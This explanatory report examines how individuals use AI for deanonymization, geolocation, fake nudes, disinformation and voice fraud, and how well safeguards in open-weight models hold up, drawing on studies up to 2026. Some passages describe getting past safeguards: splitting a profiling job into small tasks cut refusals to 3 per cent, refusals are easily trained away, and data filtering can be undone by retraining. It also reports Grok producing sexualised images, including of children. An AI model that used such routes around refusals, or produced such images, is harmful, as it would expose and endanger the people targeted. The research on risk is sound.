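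In New York, Strava's activity map merged millions of jogs into a blur. But Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) pointed out that it also included routes only one person had recorded, so a single soldier's patrol could be visible. Most of the military bases on the map already appeared in satellite pictures, but the map also showed where people moved in and around them, which is more useful to an attacker. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reported that the US military responded by re-examining its security policies.

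Strava had not meant to publish military information, and each soldier had shared only a run. Removing the names did not help, because anyone could guess that people jogging in circles in an otherwise empty part of a war zone were soldiers. A student with no budget found the problem before the company or the military had dealt with it.

### How harmless facts identify someone

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that birth date, sex and postcode together are unique for about 87 per cent of Americans. Each fact alone does little to identify a person, since more than 11,000 Americans share a typical full birth date, about half share a sex, and thousands share a postcode.

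A simplified calculation shows why the combination is so much more revealing. If people's birth dates are spread over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible dates, and 58,400 combinations of date and sex. Suppose a postcode area has 8,000 residents. The chance that none of the other 7,999 has the same combination as a given resident is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

The exact agreement with Sweeney's figure is partly luck, since real postcodes vary in size and birth dates are not spread evenly. But the calculation shows how much each fact contributes. If the investigator knows that the person lives in a town of 100,000 but not the postcode, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

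Less obvious facts can also identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four places and times single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. It also describes how researchers identified Netflix customers by matching film ratings, which the company had published without names, with public reviews on the film website IMDb. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix exercise with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through several steps. When given the fewest ratings, the agents identified 79 per cent of the people, compared with 56 per cent for an older matching method.

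### Inferring attributes from posts

The Netflix ratings came in tables, but most of what people reveal online is in ordinary prose, which until recently a person had to read. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could read it instead. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of residence, from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The clues were often indirect. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" at a junction probably lives in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common.

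GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave the right answer on its first guess 85.5 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 98 per cent, and least accurate on income, at 63 per cent. The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. They estimated that the models were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, which would reduce the 112 hours to about half an hour.

The researchers did not ask the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the score measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers. Unlike the models, those readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location was still about 55 per cent, down from 86.

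### From attributes to a name

Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old engineer in Melbourne does not identify them. Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process of getting from anonymous posts to a name. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web.

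The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. It named 25 people wrongly and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say the same work could take a dedicated human investigator hours, though they did not compare the agent with human investigators.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real identity are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Their agent did less well on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. As far as the researchers could verify, it correctly named 9 of the 33 scientists, and it apparently misidentified two more.

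In a larger test, they started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it found 45 per cent of the people. An adaptation of the old Netflix method found 0.1 per cent. A third test tried to link two sets of posts by Reddit users who discuss films, and the system did better when it had more data. With 90 per cent of its matches correct, it linked 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

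All three tests used people who had a match to find. In real use many targets have none, which raises the same problem as false matches in a face search. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of names that are right, which in simpler notation is:

πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, r is the share of matched targets whom the system names correctly, w is the share of matched targets whom it names wrongly, and f is the share of people without a match to whom it gives a name anyway. Suppose r is 50 per cent and both w and f are 1 per cent. If every target has a match, 98 per cent of the names are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, about a third of the names are right. Lermen and colleagues calculate that with a stricter threshold for accepting a name, 90 per cent of their system's names could be right while it still found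 9 per cent of the people who have a match, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

### Open-weight models and missing data

Lermen and colleagues used commercial models, whose providers can in principle refuse or monitor such requests. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found that downloadable (open-weight) models do equally well. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, disguised the direct identifiers, and asked models to name the person. The five best set-ups succeeded on 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews, taking between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. Two of the five used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Three open-weight models could name 15 to 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

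Wen and Li also tried their method on all 1,250 real interviews in the Anthropic collection and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with the one for the synthetic interviews, because the researchers used a smaller model on the real interviews and had no list of true names to check the matches against. The synthetic interviews describe people who had put a lot about themselves online, which most workers have not done, so the lower figure is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary person who gives an anonymous interview, and the higher one to the risk for somebody with a public career.

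The main obstacle was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91 per cent of the time, but even the best set-up reached such a page for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Better reasoning cannot make up for unpublished information, though a better search may find what earlier ones missed.

Masking names gave little protection. In a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, at least one model could still identify 85 per cent after standard software had masked the names. A description of an unusual job, a project and a period of years can be as distinctive as a name.

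### Building a profile from a name

An attacker may already know a person's name and want to find out everything else about them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 consenting computer scientists. Their program started with each person's name and employer, then searched the web repeatedly, using what it found to decide where to look next. People then checked every fact. The table gives averages per person.

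| Investigator | Facts found | Correct | Time | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | None |
| Program with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Program with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| Program with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |

The researchers put the cost at under $3 a person. The experts made no errors but found far less, though they might have found more with more time. At 93 per cent accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and a reader has no easy way to tell which. Academics publish their employers, papers and photographs as part of their work, so Chen and colleagues describe the sample as a worst case.

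Gemini's own research tool refused every request, but the same model refused only 3 per cent when called by the researchers' program, which broke the job into searches, summaries and comparisons. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse because each of these small tasks looks like ordinary office work.

### Locating photographs

Bellingcat's investigators placed the MH17 pictures by hand. General-purpose models can now do part of this work, and the online game GeoGuessr provides a convenient test. Players see a street somewhere in the world and guess where it is. The score falls with the distance d, in kilometres, between the guess and the true location:

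S = 5000 × e^(−10d / 14,917)

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *GeoGuesser Bench*, partly on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 kilometres. The comparison is loose because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

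Ordinary people do far worse. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of the game missed by 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres on average, and the leading models beat them. A model therefore gives an untrained person much of what top players spend years learning about road markings, plants and building styles.

A guess that misses by 207 kilometres cannot identify a house, but people's own photographs often contain more clues than a picture of a random street. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and found poor results on generic street views but 61 per cent accuracy on pictures resembling those on social media. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, used Korean street views and found that revealing captions mattered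 more than the model's size or design. The models were also biased towards big cities, so they may be less reliable for people who live elsewhere.

Some older tests understate what general-purpose models can do compared with specialised ones. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in most standard collections, more than half of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so a specialised system could score well by recognising a photographer's habits. When the researchers removed this overlap from two of the collections, general-purpose models rose to first and second place.

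Professional investigators still have reasons for caution. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests on its staff's holiday photographs, and Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, did better than most of the language models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Those models are now old, but CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that users cannot tell when a model is making up its answer, and a higher average score does not solve that problem. When Mao and colleagues asked current models to look around a starting point and find, read or count objects, the best succeeded 35 per cent of the time.

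### Which labour has become cheap

The MH17 team had to find relevant posts among thousands, pick out the clues, think of places or people that might fit, and compare them. Software can now do much of this for a few dollars, at least when the target is a person with a substantial public record. Reading and searching used to take most of the time, which is why investigators reserved such work for important targets. Lermen and colleagues likewise say that models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a lower cost.

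Checking the answer has not become easier to the same degree. Bellingcat's case was convincing because the team compared the launcher with many others, explained the one feature that did not fit, and published the material for others to examine. None of the tests described here covers such an investigation from beginning to end. Software also cannot obtain a passport file that is not online or examine a burnt field on site.

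Some users need less proof than others. Evidence of a war crime has to withstand challenge in court, and Bellingcat now has a Justice & Accountability Unit, which its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists alongside its newsroom and volunteer community. A stalker needs no such proof and can test a guess by going to the address. Stalkers also often know their victims, so they can search using details a stranger would lack, such as a birth date, friends' names or a favourite café.

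Errors can hurt people unconnected to the case. When Wen and Li's models had the right person in their search results but gave a wrong answer, 82 per cent of those answers named a specific individual. An online mob may publish a name that an investigator would discard after checking it.

Higgins founded Bellingcat partly to teach these methods to anyone who wanted to learn, and he could not choose who read the guides. Bellingcat kept most of its research on the soldiers of the 53rd Brigade private and gave it to the official investigators. A person who runs the same kind of search with a downloaded model decides alone what to publish about the people they find.

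## Case histories: image, voice and text generators adapted by individuals

A person who wants to fabricate a picture, a voice or a news article needs only a sample and a program to imitate it, whereas an investigator can find only facts that somebody has published. Since 2019, individuals have built such programs from methods and models that universities and companies released.

### DeepNude

On June 23, 2019, an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto released DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He told Vice, in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, that he had started studying AI about two years earlier. He decided to sell the program after other start-ups had failed and he needed money.

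Alberto started with pix2pix, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2017. It trains two neural networks against each other. One converts an input picture into an output picture, such as an outline of a cat into a picture of a cat, and the other learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. Alberto trained his version on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women, which he said were easier to find online than those of men.

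The program took about 30 seconds per picture on an ordinary computer, and a version without the large watermark cost $50. Vice's reporters needed no technical skill to install it. Sharp, well-lit photographs of women in bikinis produced passably realistic fakes, while unusual angles and low resolution often spoiled the result. Alberto said he had asked himself whether the program was right and concluded, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year."

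He withdrew it on June 27. In those few days it had drawn more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads, according to SBS's *‘I felt violated’: Hundreds of deep nudes on forum reveal growing issue*.

The trained model was only 2.1 gigabytes, and the program downloaded it once from a cloud server after installation. The developers shut the server down, but the copies in circulation already included the model. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reports that within days people were sharing cracked copies of the paid version, some containing malware, and programmers had fixed bugs, removed the watermarks and reconstructed the source code. It also reports that one chat server for people who wanted the software had over 20,000 members. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, promised to delete the copies, but by then the code was all over the internet,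 as Poynter (2019) reported. The creators also sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, according to the deepfake-monitoring company Sensity, cited by SBS.

The copying assumption failed in about a week, though partly because of how Alberto chose to sell his program. If he had kept the model on his own server and sold only the finished pictures, he could have switched it off.

### The successors

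By 2020 a free bot on the messaging service Telegram was also making fake nudes, and people could use it from a phone. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) calls the bot an evolution of DeepNude, and the full report says it probably ran an open-source version of that software. ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* reports that users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. That count excludes women whose fake images were only kept or sent privately.

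The business then moved to websites. In 2023 the research firm Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million unique visitors in one month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites, which together averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Both figures are far above DeepNude's half a million, though not every visitor makes a picture. The growth rate is uncertain because the two searches were different and a person who visits three sites may be counted three times.

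A customer of these sites typically gets a few free images and then pays between 10 and 50 cents for each one. The publication Indicator, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), estimates that the whole trade is worth over $36 million. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that groups of connected operators often ran several of the sites. One programmer could start this trade, but Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites it examined now relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery.

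### Why twenty pictures are enough

DeepNude needed 10,000 photographs because Alberto had to teach a network what bodies look like. Someone who starts with a modern image generator can skip that step, because its developer has already trained it on captioned pictures from the web, sometimes billions of them. Those pictures included pornography, and the generator can already draw varied faces, bodies and lighting. To make it draw a particular person, the user only has to teach it what distinguishes that person's face from others.

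The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An image model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a table W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is small. The training program then adjusts r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 with r set to 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million, or 1.6 per cent. Training needs extra memory for every number it adjusts, so with this reduction a good gaming computer can do the job. The resulting file is also small, and people can share it without the rest of the model.

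Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, that adapting a model can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. The last two figures come from an online tutorial, so they may be optimistic, and some of the most popular adaptations used about 200 pictures. Even if the job took ten times as long, renting an H100 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier would cost $5.

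Newer models often don't need to be adapted to depict a particular person. The user supplies one photograph, and the model edits or animates it. Face search networks also handle new faces without retraining.

### Counting the downloadable variants

On one large model-sharing site, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 adapted models that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. People uploaded almost 2,400 more in December 2024.

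To find out whom such models depict, the researchers also checked 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular model families, on two sites. They classed 2,083 as deepfake models of identifiable people and, judging by the names, 96 per cent of those people were women. Of the 100 most downloaded models with the celebrity tag, 98 depicted performers or internet personalities. But the tag also covered less famous people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

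Very few people did most of this work. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Users had tipped the makers of all these models a total of about $1,500 on the site, so the makers weren't doing it for the money, at least not there.

The count measures the supply of tools rather than abuse. Nobody knows how many pictures the downloads produced or how many of those were sexual. The makers had tagged 14.5 per cent of the models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so they had a reason to leave such tags out.

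The site later banned these models under pressure from payment companies. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user there was offering more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of political figures. The targets included the former official, sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The files broke Hugging Face's rules, and the company had removed similar ones after press reports the year before.

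General-purpose tools on the platform can do the same without any special file. In the same month, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine of the leading image-editing models there on an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven undressed the person when asked directly.

### From celebrities to acquaintances

The Oxford count covers what makers chose to publish, which skews it towards celebrities. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on an anonymous forum where users post a photograph and ask others to turn it into pornography. In 41 days from late January 2026 they collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos. Their software classified 55.8 per cent as showing people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research.

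Part of that difference comes from the choice of forum, because the main site in the earlier research allowed requests only for celebrities, while this board allowed them for anyone. The classifier was also right on only 88 of 100 sampled pictures. But users requested ordinary people almost three times as often as celebrities, which shows what they want when a site lets them choose. They can now target a classmate as easily as an actress because they no longer need twenty photographs.

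Here too a few people produced much of the output, and the most active made 780 items, or about 19 a day. Most of the tools were open-weight, and one downloadable video model accounted for two thirds of the videos. Cui and colleagues also traced the adapted sexual models that users recommended to one another. Nearly all were on an archive that keeps models from other sites, and 63 per cent of the models there had been deleted from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

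Yet the largest known output of sexualised images came from a leading company's product, xAI's chatbot Grok. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok generated 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 on the forum, although "sexualised" is a looser category than the one Cui and colleagues used. Grok was built into the social network X, so users could ask for a picture in a reply to a woman's own post. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, and according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Grok appears to have stopped complying with such requests. A large company can do harm on a scale that no hobbyist matches, but it can also restrict its own product, whereas nobody can restrict thousands of downloaded copies of a model.

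### The victims

UNICEF estimates that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. In a survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. Both figures appear in the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys with broader questions. In one, 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In the other, 13 per cent of British teenagers had "experienced" one, which can include just seeing it.

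These numbers measure different things and cannot be added together. Thorn's 6 per cent alone would mean more than a million teenagers in the United States. Surveys miss victims who never learn that a picture exists, and some respondents may report a rumour. But even a tenth of Thorn's figure would mean a hundred thousand or more teenagers in one country. Hawkins and colleagues quote an estimate that 99 per cent of sexual deepfakes target women and girls.

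A fake nude can do harm even if only a few classmates or an employer see it, and a blackmailer may show it only to the victim. It can also do harm without deceiving anyone. The law professor Danielle Citron told Vice about a deepfake victim who felt as though thousands of people had seen her naked. Anyone who can make such a picture can therefore hurt someone with it, and a lack of money or skill doesn't prevent them.

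### GPT-4chan

Text meant to influence opinion needs an audience. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed that he had trained a language model on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories, and let it post there. He started with GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it on a published collection of 134.5 million posts. The project took roughly three months, according to The Gradient (2022).

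The training was cheap. Assuming 40 tokens a post and a single pass through the collection, the formula given earlier yields:

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (5.4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100 could do that in under six days, for about $270 at $2 an hour.

Kilcher first ran one bot, whose posts carried the flag of the Seychelles. After 48 hours many users had worked out that it was a bot, partly because it kept posting empty replies. Most had not noticed that he had added nine more after the first 24 hours. The Next Web reports that together the bots wrote over 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of all posts on the board. By the end they had written over 30,000.

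One person briefly produced a substantial share of a busy forum's conversation. The effect on its readers is unknown. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, and hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning it. Kilcher called it a prank and asked his critics for one concrete instance of harm. The Gradient replied that nobody would excuse the release of a malware kit because no damage had come to light within days. That is a good argument against publishing the model, but it doesn't show that the posts changed anybody's mind, and such an effect would be hard to detect on a board already full of similar opinions. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it, and others put up copies.

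Kilcher also argued that he had not made such campaigns easier, because he kept the posting software private and most websites require users to log in. He said that even 4chan eventually blocked him. Other people could easily copy the model, but they would still need a way to get its posts in front of readers.

### CounterCloud

In April 2023, an engineer using the name Nea Paw began work on CounterCloud, a system to automate a whole disinformation campaign. It collected items from a chosen list of news feeds and Twitter accounts, and one module selected which to rebut. A language model then wrote an article or a tweet against them. Other tools generated fake journalists, with photographs and biographies, and fake readers' comments. The test campaign attacked Russian state media and Donald Trump.

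Paw, the only developer, had a working system within a month. According to Paw's video, the complete project took two people two months and cost less than $400 a month to run. Most of it used OpenAI's commercial models. Switching to an open-weight model took another two weeks, and Paw thought the results were almost as good.

Paw also judged the output convincing 90 per cent of the time, but never released it to the public. Renée DiResta, who then studied influence campaigns at Stanford, found the articles and journalist profiles fairly convincing. She added that getting fake content widely shared is difficult, though a campaign can pay influential users to spread it. Her comments appear in Dhaka Tribune's *It takes only $400 to develop AI bot machines* (2023), a reprint of a Wired report.

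A more recent experiment was more automated but no more realistic. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes AI agents that chose their own stories, tracked who saw them and adjusted the campaign. *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, from TechLetters, adds that the main runs used an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. The agents worked inside a simulated social network, so their success there is weak evidence of how human readers would respond.

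### The price of attention

The evidence is better that small models can persuade people who read their output. Puri, whose simulations suggest that old chips could run such campaigns, cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But the participants read the text because a researcher asked them to, whereas an operator of fake accounts would first have to get people's attention.

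NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, spent €252 on sponsored posts on five social networks and received 17,442 fake comments and 206,234 views, at about €1.20 per thousand views. It also got only 200 likes, which suggests that few viewers cared. Text is cheap to generate and fairly cheap to put in front of people, but neither GPT-4chan nor CounterCloud provides evidence that a lone operator can change many people's opinions.

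### A cloned voice

A fraudster needs to convince only one listener. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 urgently to a supplier in Hungary. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and paid. When the fraudsters called again to ask for more, he was suspicious because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and described the case to *The Wall Street Journal* without naming the company.

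Although the loss is well documented, nobody identified the callers or the AI software that the insurer believed they had used to imitate the voice. The number of people involved, their costs and the recordings they started from are therefore unknown. A talented impressionist could also have imitated the voice. The fraud also required knowing whom to ring and which request would sound normal.

Small models have been able to imitate voices for years. Puri cites a study in which listeners recognised synthetic speech only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The recordings came from small open-source models, some with fewer than 10 million parameters. How often criminals use such models is much less certain. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of American adults said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. That figure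 may be unreliable, because a person who hears a familiar voice on a bad line can rarely tell whether a computer produced it, and because McAfee sells protection against fraud.

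## Controlled experiments: modified open models and novices with AI help

The makers of DeepNude and GPT-4chan altered published models to do things that required little expertise. Helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network is much harder, and researchers have tested how much of this a small actor could achieve. Some have retrained open-weight models to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Others have given one group of novices access to AI and compared their work with that of a group who had only the internet.

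### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the part of an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but knew machine learning well, could collect specialised data and could spend more than a million dollars on computing. They also used OpenAI's own training software, which no outsider has.

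Anyone with modest skill and a small budget can remove a downloaded model's trained refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore focused on what further training could add in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the modified model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. So the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology holds for OpenAI's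 tests but not for SecureBio's.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had placed o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The margin in biology was probably narrow, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

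In cybersecurity, extra training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions raised the model's score on harder, professional puzzles by less than the margin of error, leaving it below o3. On simulated company networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures had causes largely unrelated to hacking, as the models misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled their tools or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network somebody would probably notice.

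The attacker in this study was much richer than most small actors, but the results are not an upper limit on what small actors could achieve. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the project ended when OpenAI had to decide on the release, whereas outsiders can keep improving a published model for years. The researchers also did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

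### The same comparison a year later

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 83 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists six open-weight models that score between 87 and 91 per cent on the same questions. On a test of repairing real software, o3 scored 69 per cent and the six models score between 71 and 81 per cent. Newer open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, have advanced further since then.

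These are general tests, and a good score on them does not prove that a model can help with a weapon. But even without malicious training, models that people can now download are stronger in general than the one OpenAI used for comparison. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 applied to one release and is no reason to feel reassured about open models in late 2026. The cybersecurity results became outdated even faster. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that by April 2026 a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

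OpenAI also based its decision to publish gpt-oss on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so publishing the new model would add little to what attackers had. Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider the absolute level of danger too, because small increases can add up. If every new model scores two points above the best earlier one, each developer can truthfully say that the difference is within the margin of error, but after ten releases the scores have risen by twenty points.

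Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, made a similar comparison when it released Inkling in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token. The company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, gave four outside organisations early access, and tested variants with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. It concluded that Inkling would not add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about its own model, but the existing models were much stronger by the time Inkling was released. Thinking Machines Lab calls such a finding important but not sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

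### Leaving the knowledge out

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might try to train a model that has no dangerous capabilities in the first place. OpenAI had halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but this made no visible difference. The model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

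In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For the others, software first removed documents that seemed related to biological threats, and the strictest filter discarded 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

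O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. They therefore built two stricter versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that presented each answer separately, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

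The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods. That is a considerable advance, but the earlier methods set a low standard. By the formula used throughout, the retraining takes:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

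Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost under $100. The retraining needs 1,800 times less compute than the original training and would take about nine hours on one H100. They note that the estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable collection of text, and that some attackers lack the skill to retrain a model at all. For now, those two obstacles matter far more than the price.

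O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use the answer when given a document containing it. A further safeguard, applied after training, reduced this ability, but no defence they tried withstood retraining and supplied documents together. They point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it, so the model adds less. A novice who would not understand the document might still gain a good deal from the model.

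### Evo 2 and the protein models

Some AI models work on biological sequences rather than language. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. The model is useful for medicine, and BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that it predicted the effects of certain human mutations, including some in a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Because anyone can download Evo 2, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data.

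Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested that exclusion by training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model became better at predicting sequences from viruses it had not been trained on. It also outperformed a version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria, so the gain did not come merely from extra training. They then tested whether the model could identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. It scored only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the retraining had included no Covid sequences.

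Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a separate test, which also found that a small set of related viruses was enough to restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that some of it had remained despite the filtering. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no background in biology used an AI coding assistant to repeat the work of Black and colleagues in a weekend for about $760. However, the improvement on unfamiliar viruses was not statistically significant, and Righetti et al. consider the present risk low.

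None of this shows how much the exclusion originally achieved, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own models, making filtered and unfiltered versions of an established protein model design, ESM-2, in five sizes. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

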